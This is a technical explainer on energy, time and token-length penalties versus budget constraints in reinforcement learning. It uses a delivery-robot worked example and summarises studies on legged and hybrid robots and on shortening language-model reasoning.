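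Whatever the weight, no other plan earns more than the selected one with the same energy or less, because such a plan would have a higher penalised total and the robot would have chosen it instead. The highest penalised total also limits how much a plan that uses more energy could earn. At λ = 0.1, that total is 27 − 9 = 18, from A, B and C. A plan that stays within 100 Wh has a penalty of at most 10, so it can earn at most 28, which is 1 more than A, B and C earn. For some batteries, no fixed weight selects the best plan. With 80 Wh, for example, the best plan is A, B and D, which is not selected at any weight.

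The shadow price depends on the size of the battery. Because the jobs are all-or-nothing, one extra Wh would add nothing to the 100 Wh plan. The robot would need 20 more to fit in job D. If D were a batch of small parcels with the same value per Wh, the robot could deliver some of them with its last 10 Wh, and each extra Wh would earn 0.1, which would be the shadow price. If the robot could split all the jobs like this, the price would be 0.3 with a 40 Wh battery and 0.2 with a 60 Wh one. Above 120 Wh the price is zero because the robot can do every job, and a penalty then makes sense only if energy has a cost of its own, such as the electricity bill. A weight that suits one day's jobs may also be wrong for the next day's.

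The rule also applies to a token budget shared across many questions. At λ = 0.0002 per token, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. If they would raise it by 30 points on some questions and 5 on others, the extra tokens should go to the first group.

### The opportunity cost of time

While the robot does one job, it can't do others, and the reward it could have earned from them is the opportunity cost of its time. If the robot earns 6 units an hour on average, it earns an average of 1 unit in ten minutes, so a ten-minute job is worth taking only if it earns more than 1 unit.

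The rule follows from the aim of earning as much as possible per hour over a long period. Suppose the robot earns R in T hours, so its average rate is ρ = R/T. A job that is worth v and takes t hours changes the average to (R + v)/(T + t), which is higher than before exactly when

v > ρt

The average rate ρ (rho) is therefore a penalty weight for time. If ρ is 6 units an hour and each step takes one minute, the flat penalty κ should be 0.1 units per step.

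ρ is hard to calculate because it depends on which jobs the robot takes. As an example, we can ignore energy and assume that the robot repeats the same round all week. Jobs A and D take 40 minutes each, B and C take 60 minutes each, and loading and driving add 110 minutes to every round. With no penalty on time, the robot takes all four jobs and earns 30 units in 310 minutes, or 5.8 an hour. At that rate, 40 minutes are worth 3.9 units, which is more than D's value of 3. Without D, the robot earns 27 units in 270 minutes, or 6 an hour. At 6 an hour, A, B and C are still worth taking and D still isn't, so ρ stays at 6. The time penalty for the whole round then equals the round's value, since 6 × 4.5 hours = 27. Average-reward reinforcement learning similarly estimates ρ during training and subtracts the estimate from the reward at each step.

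All this assumes that the robot can use the time it saves. If the next round can't start until morning, finishing ten minutes early adds no reward. If energy and time are both scarce, a job is worth doing only if its reward exceeds λe + ρt, where ρ is now the average reward per hour after subtracting the energy penalties. Using energy also takes up time later, because the robot has to recharge. A 120 W charger needs half a minute to replace each Wh. At 6 units an hour, the robot forgoes 0.05 units of reward in that time.

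### Sweeping the weight

For a walking robot, nobody knows in advance how much another joule would improve performance. *ECO* (2026), which concerns humanoid walking, notes that energy weights are hard to tune because they have no clear physical meaning. Designers usually run a sweep, training a separate policy at each of several weights and plotting task success against consumption. The right order of magnitude is often unknown, so it makes sense to space the first weights widely, for example at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and then add more where behaviour changes. Because behaviour can change abruptly, a sweep of the delivery robot at only 0.05 and 0.25 would produce one plan that uses too much energy and another that leaves half the battery unused, but miss the best plan between them.

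The slope of the plot shows the trade-off in units the owner cares about. Going from A and B to A, B and C earns 8 more units for 40 more Wh, or 0.2 per Wh. A designer with a budget picks the best point within it. Without a budget, the designer can keep moving towards higher consumption as long as the extra success is worth more than the extra resource.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a sweep of this kind for the length penalty on a language model. At a weight of 1.0, responses became much shorter, but the model improved little over its starting point. Lowering the weight made responses steadily longer, while performance first rose and then levelled off near 0.33, the chosen weight.

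A policy can also appear efficient because it does less, so consumption is comparable only between runs that did equal work. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained some humanoid policies with an extra reward for moving like recorded human walkers. Under the same forward commands, these policies walked at 0.86 to 1.00 metres per second, while the others reached about 1.23. Choi and colleagues therefore matched episodes by actual speed before comparing cost of transport. On its own, the extra reward lowered the cost by 8% in the raw averages and by nearly 12% at matched speeds. But the robot got stuck in 16% of its forward episodes, compared with almost none for the baseline. The cost of transport excludes episodes of less than half a metre, because dividing by a distance close to zero gives a meaningless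 number. Without the separate figure for stuck episodes, the extra reward would appear to have no drawback.

### DoubleBee, a robot that needs its most expensive motors

In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues varied the energy weight for DoubleBee, a 3.2 kg robot that balances on two wheels and carries two tilting propellers. Its wheel motors are too weak to climb more than very small steps. They estimate that it can climb a 6 cm step if its propellers carry about 46% of its weight. In simulation, it never climbed such a step with the propellers off, and hovering would have drawn about 2.5 times as much power as climbing with their help. The robot therefore needs the propeller motors, which draw the most power, but mostly while it crosses an edge.

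The penalty uses an electrical model based on measurements of the robot's hardware. For each 0.02-second control interval, the model estimates the propellers' power from their command signal and the wheels' power from their commanded speed. It leaves out the servos that tilt the propellers and the onboard electronics. Because it uses commanded speed, it also does not account for the current that a wheel draws when it stalls against a step.

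If a control step uses E joules, the deduction is

w(1 − exp(−E/20))

where w is the penalty weight. The deduction is zero when the robot uses no energy and can never exceed w. With w = 4, the weight that Li and colleagues chose, the robot drew an average of 286 W on 6 cm steps. That is 5.7 J per control step, for which it pays about 1.0. At this level the penalty is still nearly proportional to energy.

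A larger reward for early arrival also penalizes delay. Li and colleagues gave 1,000 for reaching the goal plus 9 for every step left in the 600-step episode, so a robot that arrives at step 200 receives 4,600. They chose 9 because a robot that made no progress still collected about 9 units per step, mostly from rewards for posture and propeller use. The 9 units replace the reward a robot gives up by finishing early, though only approximately, because the calculation ignores discounting.

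Training started from a policy that could balance but not climb. After 1,900 iterations without the energy penalty, the robot had learned to climb with its propellers. Training then continued for another 4,000 iterations with the penalty. To compare penalty weights, Li and colleagues started five runs from the same saved policy, gave each a different weight from 0 to 8, and trained them all for the same length of time. They tested the resulting policies on 6 cm steps.

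| Penalty weight w | Energy in one-step climbs | Episodes that cleared a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 J | 52.6% |
| 4 | 658 J | 39.8% |
| 8 | 505 J | 11.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 4 saved 11% of the energy per climb but lost about a quarter of the climbs. Clearance was about the same at 6 as at 4. Raising the penalty from 4 to 8 saved another 23% and lost 70% of the remaining climbs. The sweep measures these trade-offs but doesn't establish which is acceptable. An owner who loses a parcel with every failed climb might well prefer no penalty.

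The energy figures cover only episodes in which the robot climbed one step, so a policy gets no credit for staying at the bottom. This makes the comparison fairer, but few episodes qualify at weight 8, and those may be the easier ones, which could explain some of the drop to 505 J. Li and colleagues trained each setting only once, so they can't tell how much the curve would vary between runs.

In the same study, a simpler controller drew less power than the learned policy but used more energy. It switched its thrust between two fixed levels and drew 264 W, compared with 286 W for the learned policy. It used 707 J for a one-step climb, compared with 658 J, and cleared a step in only 28.8% of episodes.

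On the real robot, the policy trained at weight 4 cleared two 6 cm steps in 8 of 10 trials. The successful climbs averaged 823 J at the battery. The highest-energy hardware run used 1,788 J because the robot's body had wedged against a step. The electrical model underestimates the energy used by stalled wheels, so the penalty probably did too little to discourage such jams.

### LoComposition, a robot with energy to spare

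A quadruped lost much less from an energy penalty. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree Go2 to follow velocity commands over rough ground. Following a command perfectly earned 1.5 per step, and the penalty was λ times the absolute mechanical power. They chose a final λ of 0.008 per watt, so a robot using 100 W lost 0.8. They enforced limits on torque, joint speed and posture separately, reducing the reward and sometimes ending the episode when the robot exceeded them.

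The robot learned to walk at every penalty weight tested. Higher weights steadily lowered its cost of transport and gradually lowered the terrain level, a measure of how difficult a course it could handle during training. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.008 reduced the cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.28 and the terrain level from 3.72 to 3.11, averaged over 12 training runs.

The results probably differ from DoubleBee's because the Go2 had more wasted energy to remove. Without a penalty, the Go2 bounded with all its feet in the air for about a quarter of the time. The penalty changed this gait to a trot, which uses less energy and still crosses most obstacles. DoubleBee has no low-energy way to climb, so its penalty soon discouraged thrust that the task required. A penalty can also discourage effort that a quadruped needs. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement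 Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), an energy weight of 0.5 reduced joint effort so much that a real robot of a different model walked in a crouch.

If Kordos and colleagues had chosen the penalty weight by success in simulation alone, they would have chosen the wrong one. The unpenalised policy reached the highest terrain level in simulation, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts at a course with two platforms and a ramp. The penalised policy succeeded in four of five. The unpenalised policy used a bounding gait, which leaves little room for timing errors. When Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, its velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the penalised policy's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. In this case the penalty improved reliability as well as energy use, because it discouraged a gait that worked only under ideal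 conditions.

### Length penalties and learning to reason

A length penalty can interfere with learning the task. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained two small models on mathematics using several methods of shortening responses, including the adaptive length penalty, at a range of strengths. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base had not. Stronger penalties consistently made the Qwen model less accurate. The DeepSeek model did best with a moderate penalty, and its accuracy fell when responses became longer or shorter. The same DeepSeek model became slightly more accurate when Hou and colleagues shortened its reasoning with a hard cutoff.

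Nohara and colleagues suggest that a base model must discover how to reason by writing long, exploratory responses, which a penalty discourages. The idea is plausible, but it rests on one model of each kind. In a later version of their paper, they point to problem difficulty as another factor. Two other models in that version, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, kept improving with length on the hardest set, the 2025 AIME problems. On most of the easier sets, accuracy levelled off or fell at the longest lengths. If difficulty is what matters, a penalty weight tuned on easy problems will be too high for hard ones, even for a model that can already reason.

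To find out why accuracy falls at both extremes, they sampled up to 64 responses to each problem. When the DeepSeek model wrote very long responses, its most common answer was right at least as often as before, but individual answers varied more, so any one response was less likely to be correct. When it wrote very short ones, the most common answer was more often wrong. The best weight therefore depends on how people will use the model. Someone who asks the model many times and takes the most common answer should want a lower penalty than someone who asks once.

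One of their results also shows the risk of judging a weight from a single run. With the adaptive length penalty at a weight of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the weight Xiang and colleagues used, training broke down because of a numerical problem. They started again with the same settings, and the second run finished normally. Someone who tried each weight only once could easily have taken the first result as proof that the weight was too high.

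Even a model that already reasons well can collapse under a length penalty. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast GPU programs, describes a run with a length penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model of the same family. Within 10 training steps, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its reward collapsed. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) links such rapid collapses to training on problems that are too easy, which fits the way GRPO magnifies small penalties on problems the model always solves.

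### Adding the penalty late or gradually

Designers often leave the penalty out until the agent has some skill, as Li and colleagues did with DoubleBee, so that it doesn't learn to save resources by doing nothing. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes an electric vehicle that learned in five phases, with an energy weight of zero in the first four and 0.3 in the last. The weights on heading and on distance from the path fell by about a third or more in that last phase, which further increased the importance of energy relative to accurate driving. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty on cost of transport to a quadruped that can already walk, and sets its weight according to the difficulty of the terrain.

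A ramp is a gentler version of the same idea. Kordos and colleagues raised the weight in a straight line from zero to its final value over 12,000 iterations:

λ(k) = λ_max × min(k/12,000, 1)

where k is the current iteration. The agent's total reward may drop while the weight rises even if its skill doesn't, so it is better to monitor task success and consumption separately.

A schedule can affect which policy training reaches, but not which policy scores best under the final reward. Introducing the penalty late protects early exploration, but it also gives the agent time to learn resource-intensive behaviour that may be hard to unlearn. None of these robot studies isolates the benefit of waiting. Li and colleagues added the penalty late in every penalised run of their sweep, and Kordos and colleagues used the ramp in every run of theirs, so neither sweep includes a policy trained with the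 full penalty from the start.

Choi and colleagues had some success with the opposite order. They penalised the mechanical work done by a humanoid's motors early in training, then reduced this extra penalty to zero, while keeping a general penalty on effort throughout. On flat ground at 1 metre per second, policies trained with the temporary penalty had a cost of transport about 6% lower than policies trained without it. Both groups also received an early reward for moving in the commanded direction within a broad range of speeds. In a similar set-up without that reward, some policies pushed themselves along on one leg, and others walked with a much higher cost of transport. An early penalty may therefore be safe if another part of the reward discourages standing still or shuffling.

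For language models, the penalty can depend on measured performance instead of a fixed schedule. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, call this a lazy length penalty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes it as a penalty that applies only to correct answers, or switches off when accuracy in the current batch drops. The survey also describes a method that starts the penalty once the model reaches a target accuracy. On logic problems, Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 14 points with responses 40% shorter on average over the course of training. On mathematics, they report responses 33% shorter with no loss of performance.

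*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a model to judge computer code with a penalty on long responses. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but the model also spent fewer turns investigating each problem (7 instead of 10), and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The final method alternates between phases with and without the penalty. When the penalty is on, it applies only to unusually long responses that earned a high reward, and only on problems where at least a quarter of the attempts reached the top score.

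## Replacing a fixed penalty with a limit

A sweep over penalty weights can find only policies that are optimal for some fixed weight. The best policy within a budget may not be among them, however closely the designer spaces the weights. The usual alternative is to state the budget and let the training program adjust the weight until consumption stays within it.

### A budget that no weight selects

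Suppose the delivery robot may use 80 Wh a day instead of 100. Its best plan is then A, B and D, which uses exactly 80 Wh and earns 22. D earns 0.1 per Wh, so the robot takes it only if λ is no higher than 0.1. But C earns 0.2 per Wh, so the robot also takes C at any λ low enough for it to take D, and all four jobs need 120 Wh. The best plan within 80 Wh that a fixed weight reliably selects is A and B, which earns 19 and leaves 30 Wh unused.

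At exactly λ = 0.2, the robot is indifferent about C. A and B score 19 − 10 = 9, and A, B and C score 27 − 18 = 9. If the robot does C on three days in four, its average consumption is

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 Wh

and its average value is 25, which is 3 more than A, B and D earn. No other mixture of plans does better with the same average. At λ = 0.2 every plan scores at most 9 after the penalty, so a mixture that averages 80 Wh can earn at most 9 + 0.2 × 80 = 25. But the weight doesn't select this mixture either, because doing C every day or never doing it also scores 9.

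Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on the kind of limit. If 80 Wh is the daily share of a monthly electricity allowance, and the battery holds 100 Wh, the mixture is the best the robot can do. If the battery holds only 80 Wh, a robot following the mixture runs out of energy on three days in four, and the best plan is A, B and D. An average limit and a hard limit of 80 Wh therefore have different solutions, and training with a fixed λ can fail to find either.

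### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They give a small example in which every weight fails:

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

We can think of cos(x) as a model's error and sin(x) as its resource use. As x grows, the error falls and resource use rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. If the limit ε is 0.6, the best choice is x ≈ 0.64, where the error is 0.8.

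A fixed penalty replaces the limit with the objective cos(x) + c sin(x), where c is the penalty weight. The graph is an arch, so whatever the value of c, the minimum is at one of the two ends and never between them. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the error is zero but resource use is 1, well over the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the model uses no resources and has an error of 1. At c = 1, the two ends tie.

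Even the shadow price does not work as a penalty weight. At ε = 0.6 the shadow price is 0.75, and with c = 0.75 the solution to the constrained problem has a penalised error of 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, which is the worst score available.

Randomising would help here if the limit applied only on average, as it did for the robot. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gives an average resource use of 0.6 and an average error of 0.4, half the error of the best single choice. But randomising doesn't help someone who has to fit one model into a phone's memory.

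The other two arguments apply even when a suitable weight exists. One is that finding it can require repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits and wanted it to use at most half of its connections. They needed seven complete training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of this target. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven, so the example shows how much training the search can take but doesn't show any harm from overshooting.

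A second experiment does show harm from fixed penalties. A classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights tested, from 0 to 100, brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The closest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. An automatically adjusted weight met the target at 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds tested, with an accuracy of 84%. It settled at 1.83, between the fixed weights 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable fixed weight in that range.

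Finally, they argue that a limit makes designers easier to hold accountable. Anyone can check whether a robot stays within 80 Wh, and anyone can see that raising the limit to 90 relaxes the requirement. Lowering the penalty weight λ from 0.2 to 0.15 may relax it just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for limits only where there is a requirement to meet. They accept that a penalty may work better for a preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, because a limit would set a stricter cutoff than the problem justifies. They also acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

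### How a multiplier works

To adjust a multiplier, the training program repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its reward and its consumption, C.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times consumption.
3. Compare C with the budget d, and change λ in proportion to the difference.

The rule for the last step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η (eta) is a step size that the designer chooses. If the agent is over budget, λ rises, and if it is under budget, λ falls. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for wasting the resource. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price, and notes that adding one to a standard algorithm takes relatively small changes to the code.

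In this example, the delivery robot has an average limit of 80 Wh. We start λ at zero, set η to 0.001, and assume the robot finds the best plan for each λ before the next adjustment. If two plans tie, it takes the extra job.

| Round | λ | Jobs taken | Energy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D | 120 Wh | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | A, B, C, D | 120 Wh | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | A, B, C, D | 120 Wh | +0.04 |
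| 4 to 12 | 0.12 to 0.20 | A, B, C | 90 Wh | +0.01 each round |
| 13 | 0.21 | A, B | 50 Wh | −0.03 |
| 14 | 0.18 | A, B, C | 90 Wh | +0.01 |

From then on, the robot does C in three rounds out of every four. Its average consumption is 80 Wh and its average value is 25, so adjusting the multiplier produces the best mixture without anyone calculating a shadow price. However, the mixture exists only as an average over rounds. If training stops at an arbitrary round, the saved policy uses either 90 Wh or 50 Wh every day. The method also never finds A, B and D, the best plan under a hard limit, because the robot still responds to a single price in each round.

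In practice, the program adjusts the policy only slightly between changes to λ, and a neural network can learn to do C with some probability. A single saved policy can then represent the mixture if training converges.

### Oscillation and slow response

Training often doesn't settle down, because λ adds up all the past differences between consumption and the budget. λ rises for as long as consumption is over the budget, so it is at its peak when consumption finally falls to the budget, and it pushes consumption well below that level. By the time consumption climbs back, λ has fallen too far, and consumption overshoots again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this pattern in a simulated task with a cost limit of 200, where both cost and λ swung up and down throughout training.

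A smaller step size reduces this overshoot but makes λ adjust more slowly. With η = 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the delivery robot would exceed its budget for about 125 rounds before dropping job C. With η = 0.01, λ would jump from 0 to 0.4 after one round. The robot would then do only job A, λ would fall back to zero, and the robot would alternate between using 120 Wh and 20 Wh indefinitely. It would average 70 Wh, which is within the budget, and a value of 20, which is 5 below that of the best mixture.

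Stooke and colleagues recognised the standard update as integral control, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats and which corrects for accumulated error. They added the other two parts of a common industrial controller, known as PID:

λ = K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (rate of increase in consumption)

The coefficients K set the strength of each part. The proportional part reacts as soon as consumption goes over budget and fades as consumption comes back down, without waiting for the accumulated total to change. The derivative part reacts to a rapid rise in consumption before it goes far over budget. In their experiment, the swings died down and the agent broke the limit much less often. However, the controller has more settings to tune, and the derivative part can cause instability.

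In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the ordinary update either circled the solution or got stuck at one end. With a proportional term added for damping, the method found the right solution at all eight limits they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID multipliers still oscillate and respond late. They use a controller designed to reject disturbances, and report up to 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average costs. Fewer violations are a clear improvement, but lower average costs are not always one, because an agent that stays far below its budget may be giving up reward unnecessarily.

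These swings matter less in a simulator, where a robot can exceed its energy budget for a thousand rounds without harm, as long as the final policy is sound. When training involves a real robot or a paid online service, every round over budget uses real energy or money.

### What convergence does and does not guarantee

Under certain assumptions, multiplier methods provably converge to the best policy within the budget. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs rely on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. With neural networks, the problem also loses the mathematical structure that guarantees a global optimum. The program estimates consumption from a limited sample of runs, so its updates to λ are noisy.

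Convergence also doesn't guarantee that each run stays within the limit, because the multiplier limits only average use. That average covers only the conditions the agent met in training. If the robot trained on dry roads, its policy may use more than 80 Wh on average in snow.

It therefore makes sense to test the saved policy on new runs, with λ and the policy both frozen, and to record the whole distribution of consumption. Training a new policy at the final value of λ is not an equivalent check. For the delivery robot, that value would be close to 0.2, where a small change in λ determines whether the new policy uses 50 Wh or 90 Wh.

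If λ keeps rising without leveling off, the budget is often impossible to meet. With a fixed penalty, there is no such sign of the problem.

### Charging only for the excess

A fixed weight can enforce a limit if it applies only to consumption above the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. The agent then maximises

R − k × max(0, C − d)

where R is its expected task reward and k is the price of each unit over budget. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, prove that the best policy under this objective also solves the constrained problem if k is larger than the multiplier at the solution. For the delivery robot, that multiplier is 0.2. At any higher k, going above an average of 80 Wh costs more than it earns, while energy below 80 Wh is free, so the best policy is the mixture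 worth 25.

The designer no longer needs an exact weight, only one that is high enough. The designer can also penalize each day's excess separately. With k = 0.6 per Wh, A, B and C then score 27 − 6 = 21, so the robot prefers A, B and D, which score 22. This weight selects the best plan under a hard limit, which no ordinary penalty could do, but only if the robot knows its consumption in advance.

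The proof assumes that training finds the best policy, but a very high k may prevent this. Gao and colleagues note that an excessive penalty makes agents too cautious to explore. Their method uses a penalty proportional to the excess when consumption is near the limit and to the square of the excess when it is far above. A squared penalty penalizes large violations more heavily, but on its own it is too weak near the limit. For example, if each extra Wh earns a reward of 0.2 and the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the excess, the robot maximizes its reward by exceeding the limit by 10 Wh.

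### Energy-limited walking in ECO

The most detailed comparison of a fixed energy penalty with an energy limit comes from *ECO*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid robot. In simulation, the robot learned to walk at a commanded speed in 24-second episodes. *ECO* calculated energy use from the absolute mechanical power of the leg joints and, at 0.1 metres per second, limited it to 60 J per episode, or 2.5 W on average. A second limit required the left and right legs to behave almost as mirror images.

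For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained policies with a fixed energy penalty at nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. None of these policies both used little energy and kept the robot stable. Low weights failed to reduce consumption, while high ones made the robot unsteady and prone to falling. With a multiplier that started at zero, average consumption settled at about 60 J over ten training runs with different random seeds, and the robot stayed upright for nearly the whole episode. Step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all led to about 60 J, although the smallest allowed higher consumption early in training.

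They then tested the policies on the real robot, along with a conventional controller that plans its movements from a model of the robot.

| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W |
| Reinforcement learning with an energy limit | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W |

Huang and colleagues report that energy consumption was about 2.3 times as high with the fixed penalty as with the energy limit. The averages in the table give a ratio of 2.2, and adjusting for the small difference in speed changes it little. With the limit, the robot walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, and its body shook less. In simulated tests, it resisted pushes about as well as it did with the fixed penalty.

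The advantage was smaller in simulation, where the fixed-penalty policy used about 1.4 times as much power at the same commanded speed. The hardware figures come from ten 10-second runs selected for similar speeds, and power varied widely. The fixed-penalty policy used more power in three simulators and on the real robot, but how much more is less certain.

The policies also differed in how they treated symmetry, which had a fixed weight in the fixed-penalty policies and a limit in the other policy. Because the multiplier started at zero, the robot could begin learning to walk before the energy penalty grew large, much as it would with a gradual ramp. None of the nine fixed weights had that advantage. So the experiment shows that the multiplier is a practical way to train this robot, but it doesn't show that every fixed weight must fail here, as every one does in the 80 Wh example.

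Huang and colleagues still had to search for a limit, because nothing about BRUCE requires 60 J. They started from a policy that used about 100 J, tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J, and chose the lowest at which the robot still learned to walk reliably in the time allowed. A finer search could find stable policies at about 50 J. Faster walking needed new limits, 70 J at 0.15 metres per second and 80 J at 0.2. A search in joules is easier to plan than a search over weights, but the resulting limit reflects a preference for low consumption more than a requirement.

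Anyone reproducing the method needs to know whether the 60 J limit applies to discounted or undiscounted energy. The formula for the constraint discounts energy by a factor of 0.90 per control step, and the robot takes 100 steps a second, so energy used half a second into the episode counts for about half a per cent of its true amount. The formula also adds up watts without multiplying by the length of a step. Taken literally, a limit of 60 would allow a steady 6 W, and even the fixed-penalty policy would satisfy it. However, the settings list 60 J as 2.5 W × 24 s, which is an undiscounted total, and the training curves also plot undiscounted totals. In the training simulator, the finished policy used 2.2 W, or 53 J in 24 seconds. The multiplier was therefore probably adjusted using the undiscounted total, with the discount applied only in the policy's updates.

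The other detail is a sign. The printed update for the multiplier subtracts the excess from λ where it should add it:

λ ← max(0, λ − β(C − d))

Here β is the step size. Under this rule, λ would fall whenever the robot exceeded its budget, and the limit would never take effect. The formula almost certainly contains a printing error, because λ rises when energy use is too high in the paper's description of the experiments, but code copied from the formula would not work.

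Adding further limits made training harder. When Huang and colleagues also constrained foot clearance, foot speed on contact and collisions between the robot's own limbs, the robot fell sooner, and no method met the collision limit. The robot walked unnaturally with the energy limit alone. They also tried penalizing only the excess over a limit, with a fixed weight of 1. This method met both original limits but took longer to converge than the multiplier method.

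### Limits on reasoning length

LEASH, a 2025 method for shortening the reasoning of language models, applies a multiplier to tokens, with a target length as the budget. It shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 by 60% on average across mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, while performance remained competitive. The reduction depends on the target the designer chooses, so the more informative result is that the models kept most of their ability at that length.

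GRPO's rescaling of rewards cancels the multiplier λ in any group where every answer is correct. Raising λ therefore has no effect on problems that the model always solves, which may be where it wastes the most tokens.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse the general problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If the program combines reward and cost before this rescaling, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of the reward and every other cost. They instead rescale the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers, so each multiplier keeps its intended weight. LEASH combines reward and cost before rescaling, so it could have the same problem, although Girgis and colleagues did not test LEASH.

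One of their experiments uses a simulated agent with a battery. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, loses charge at every step and can stop to recharge. The rate at which it lets its battery fall below 10% and the rate at which it steps on lava are each limited to 1%. When the program combined reward and costs before rescaling them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The agent was therefore more cautious than the limits required. With separate rescaling, the rates rose towards 1% as the multipliers adjusted, and results varied less over five training runs.

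For language models, Girgis and colleagues made short answers, rather than correct ones, the main objective and set limits on how often the model could be wrong or break the required format. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model size | Combined before rescaling | Rescaled separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% correct, 247 tokens | 71.2% correct, 293 tokens |
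| 3 billion | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 80.2%, 350 tokens |
| 7 billion | 73.1%, 120 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens |

Combining first gave shorter answers at every model size, but it reduced the accuracy that the limit was supposed to protect, by more than 15 percentage points with the largest model. An older method that uses a multiplier without GRPO reached 89.1% accuracy on the same model with 328 tokens.

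Reversing the roles this way suits an owner who knows how accurate the model must be but not how many tokens it should use. The limit should go on whichever quantity has a definite requirement.

### Choosing between a penalty and a limit

A penalty is better than a limit when the owner knows what a unit of the resource is worth. If electricity has a known price and the robot can use as much as it needs, that price is the right penalty weight, and any limit would sometimes stop the robot from doing a job worth more than the electricity it requires. A penalty also suits a mild preference, such as smoother movements, for which nobody could name a threshold.

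A limit is better than a fixed penalty if the owner can say how much of the resource the agent may use, but not how much reward to subtract for each unit. If many runs share an allowance, a limit on average use across runs, enforced with a multiplier λ, suits it best. The designer then has to check that the meter adds up the same quantity that the budget limits, that the saved policy meets the budget on new runs, and that λ has stopped rising.

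If the limit must hold on every run, neither a fixed weight nor a multiplier on average consumption is enough. The agent needs to observe how much of its supply remains, and a mechanism outside the reward may have to stop it from starting a job it can't finish.

Some resources need both a price and a limit. A multiplier falls to zero when the budget is larger than the agent needs, and the agent then has no reason to avoid waste. If the delivery robot pays p per Wh for electricity and also has a monthly allowance, it can train on

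r − (p + λ)c

On days with few jobs, λ falls towards zero, but p still gives the robot a reason to take the shorter route. When demand is high, λ rises and the robot drops the jobs that earn least per Wh.

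## Letting the agent see its remaining supply

With a fixed penalty weight, an agent loses the same amount of reward for each watt-hour it uses, whether the battery is full or nearly empty. To use energy well under a hard limit, the agent must base its actions on how much is left, so designers add the remaining supply to the state.

### When the robot should decline a job

Suppose a customer offers the delivery robot a job worth 5 that uses 30 Wh. Later in the day, with probability 0.6, another customer will offer a job worth 10 that uses 20 Wh. Charge left over at the end of the day is worth nothing.

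| Charge now | Accept the first job | Decline it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Wh | 5, with too little left for the second job | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| 50 Wh | 5 + 6 = 11 | 6 |

The robot should decline the first job with 40 Wh left and accept it with 50 Wh left. No fixed penalty per Wh produces both decisions. With a penalty of λ per Wh, the robot accepts the job if 5 > 30λ, so λ must be above 0.167 for it to decline at 40 Wh and below 0.167 for it to accept at 50 Wh.

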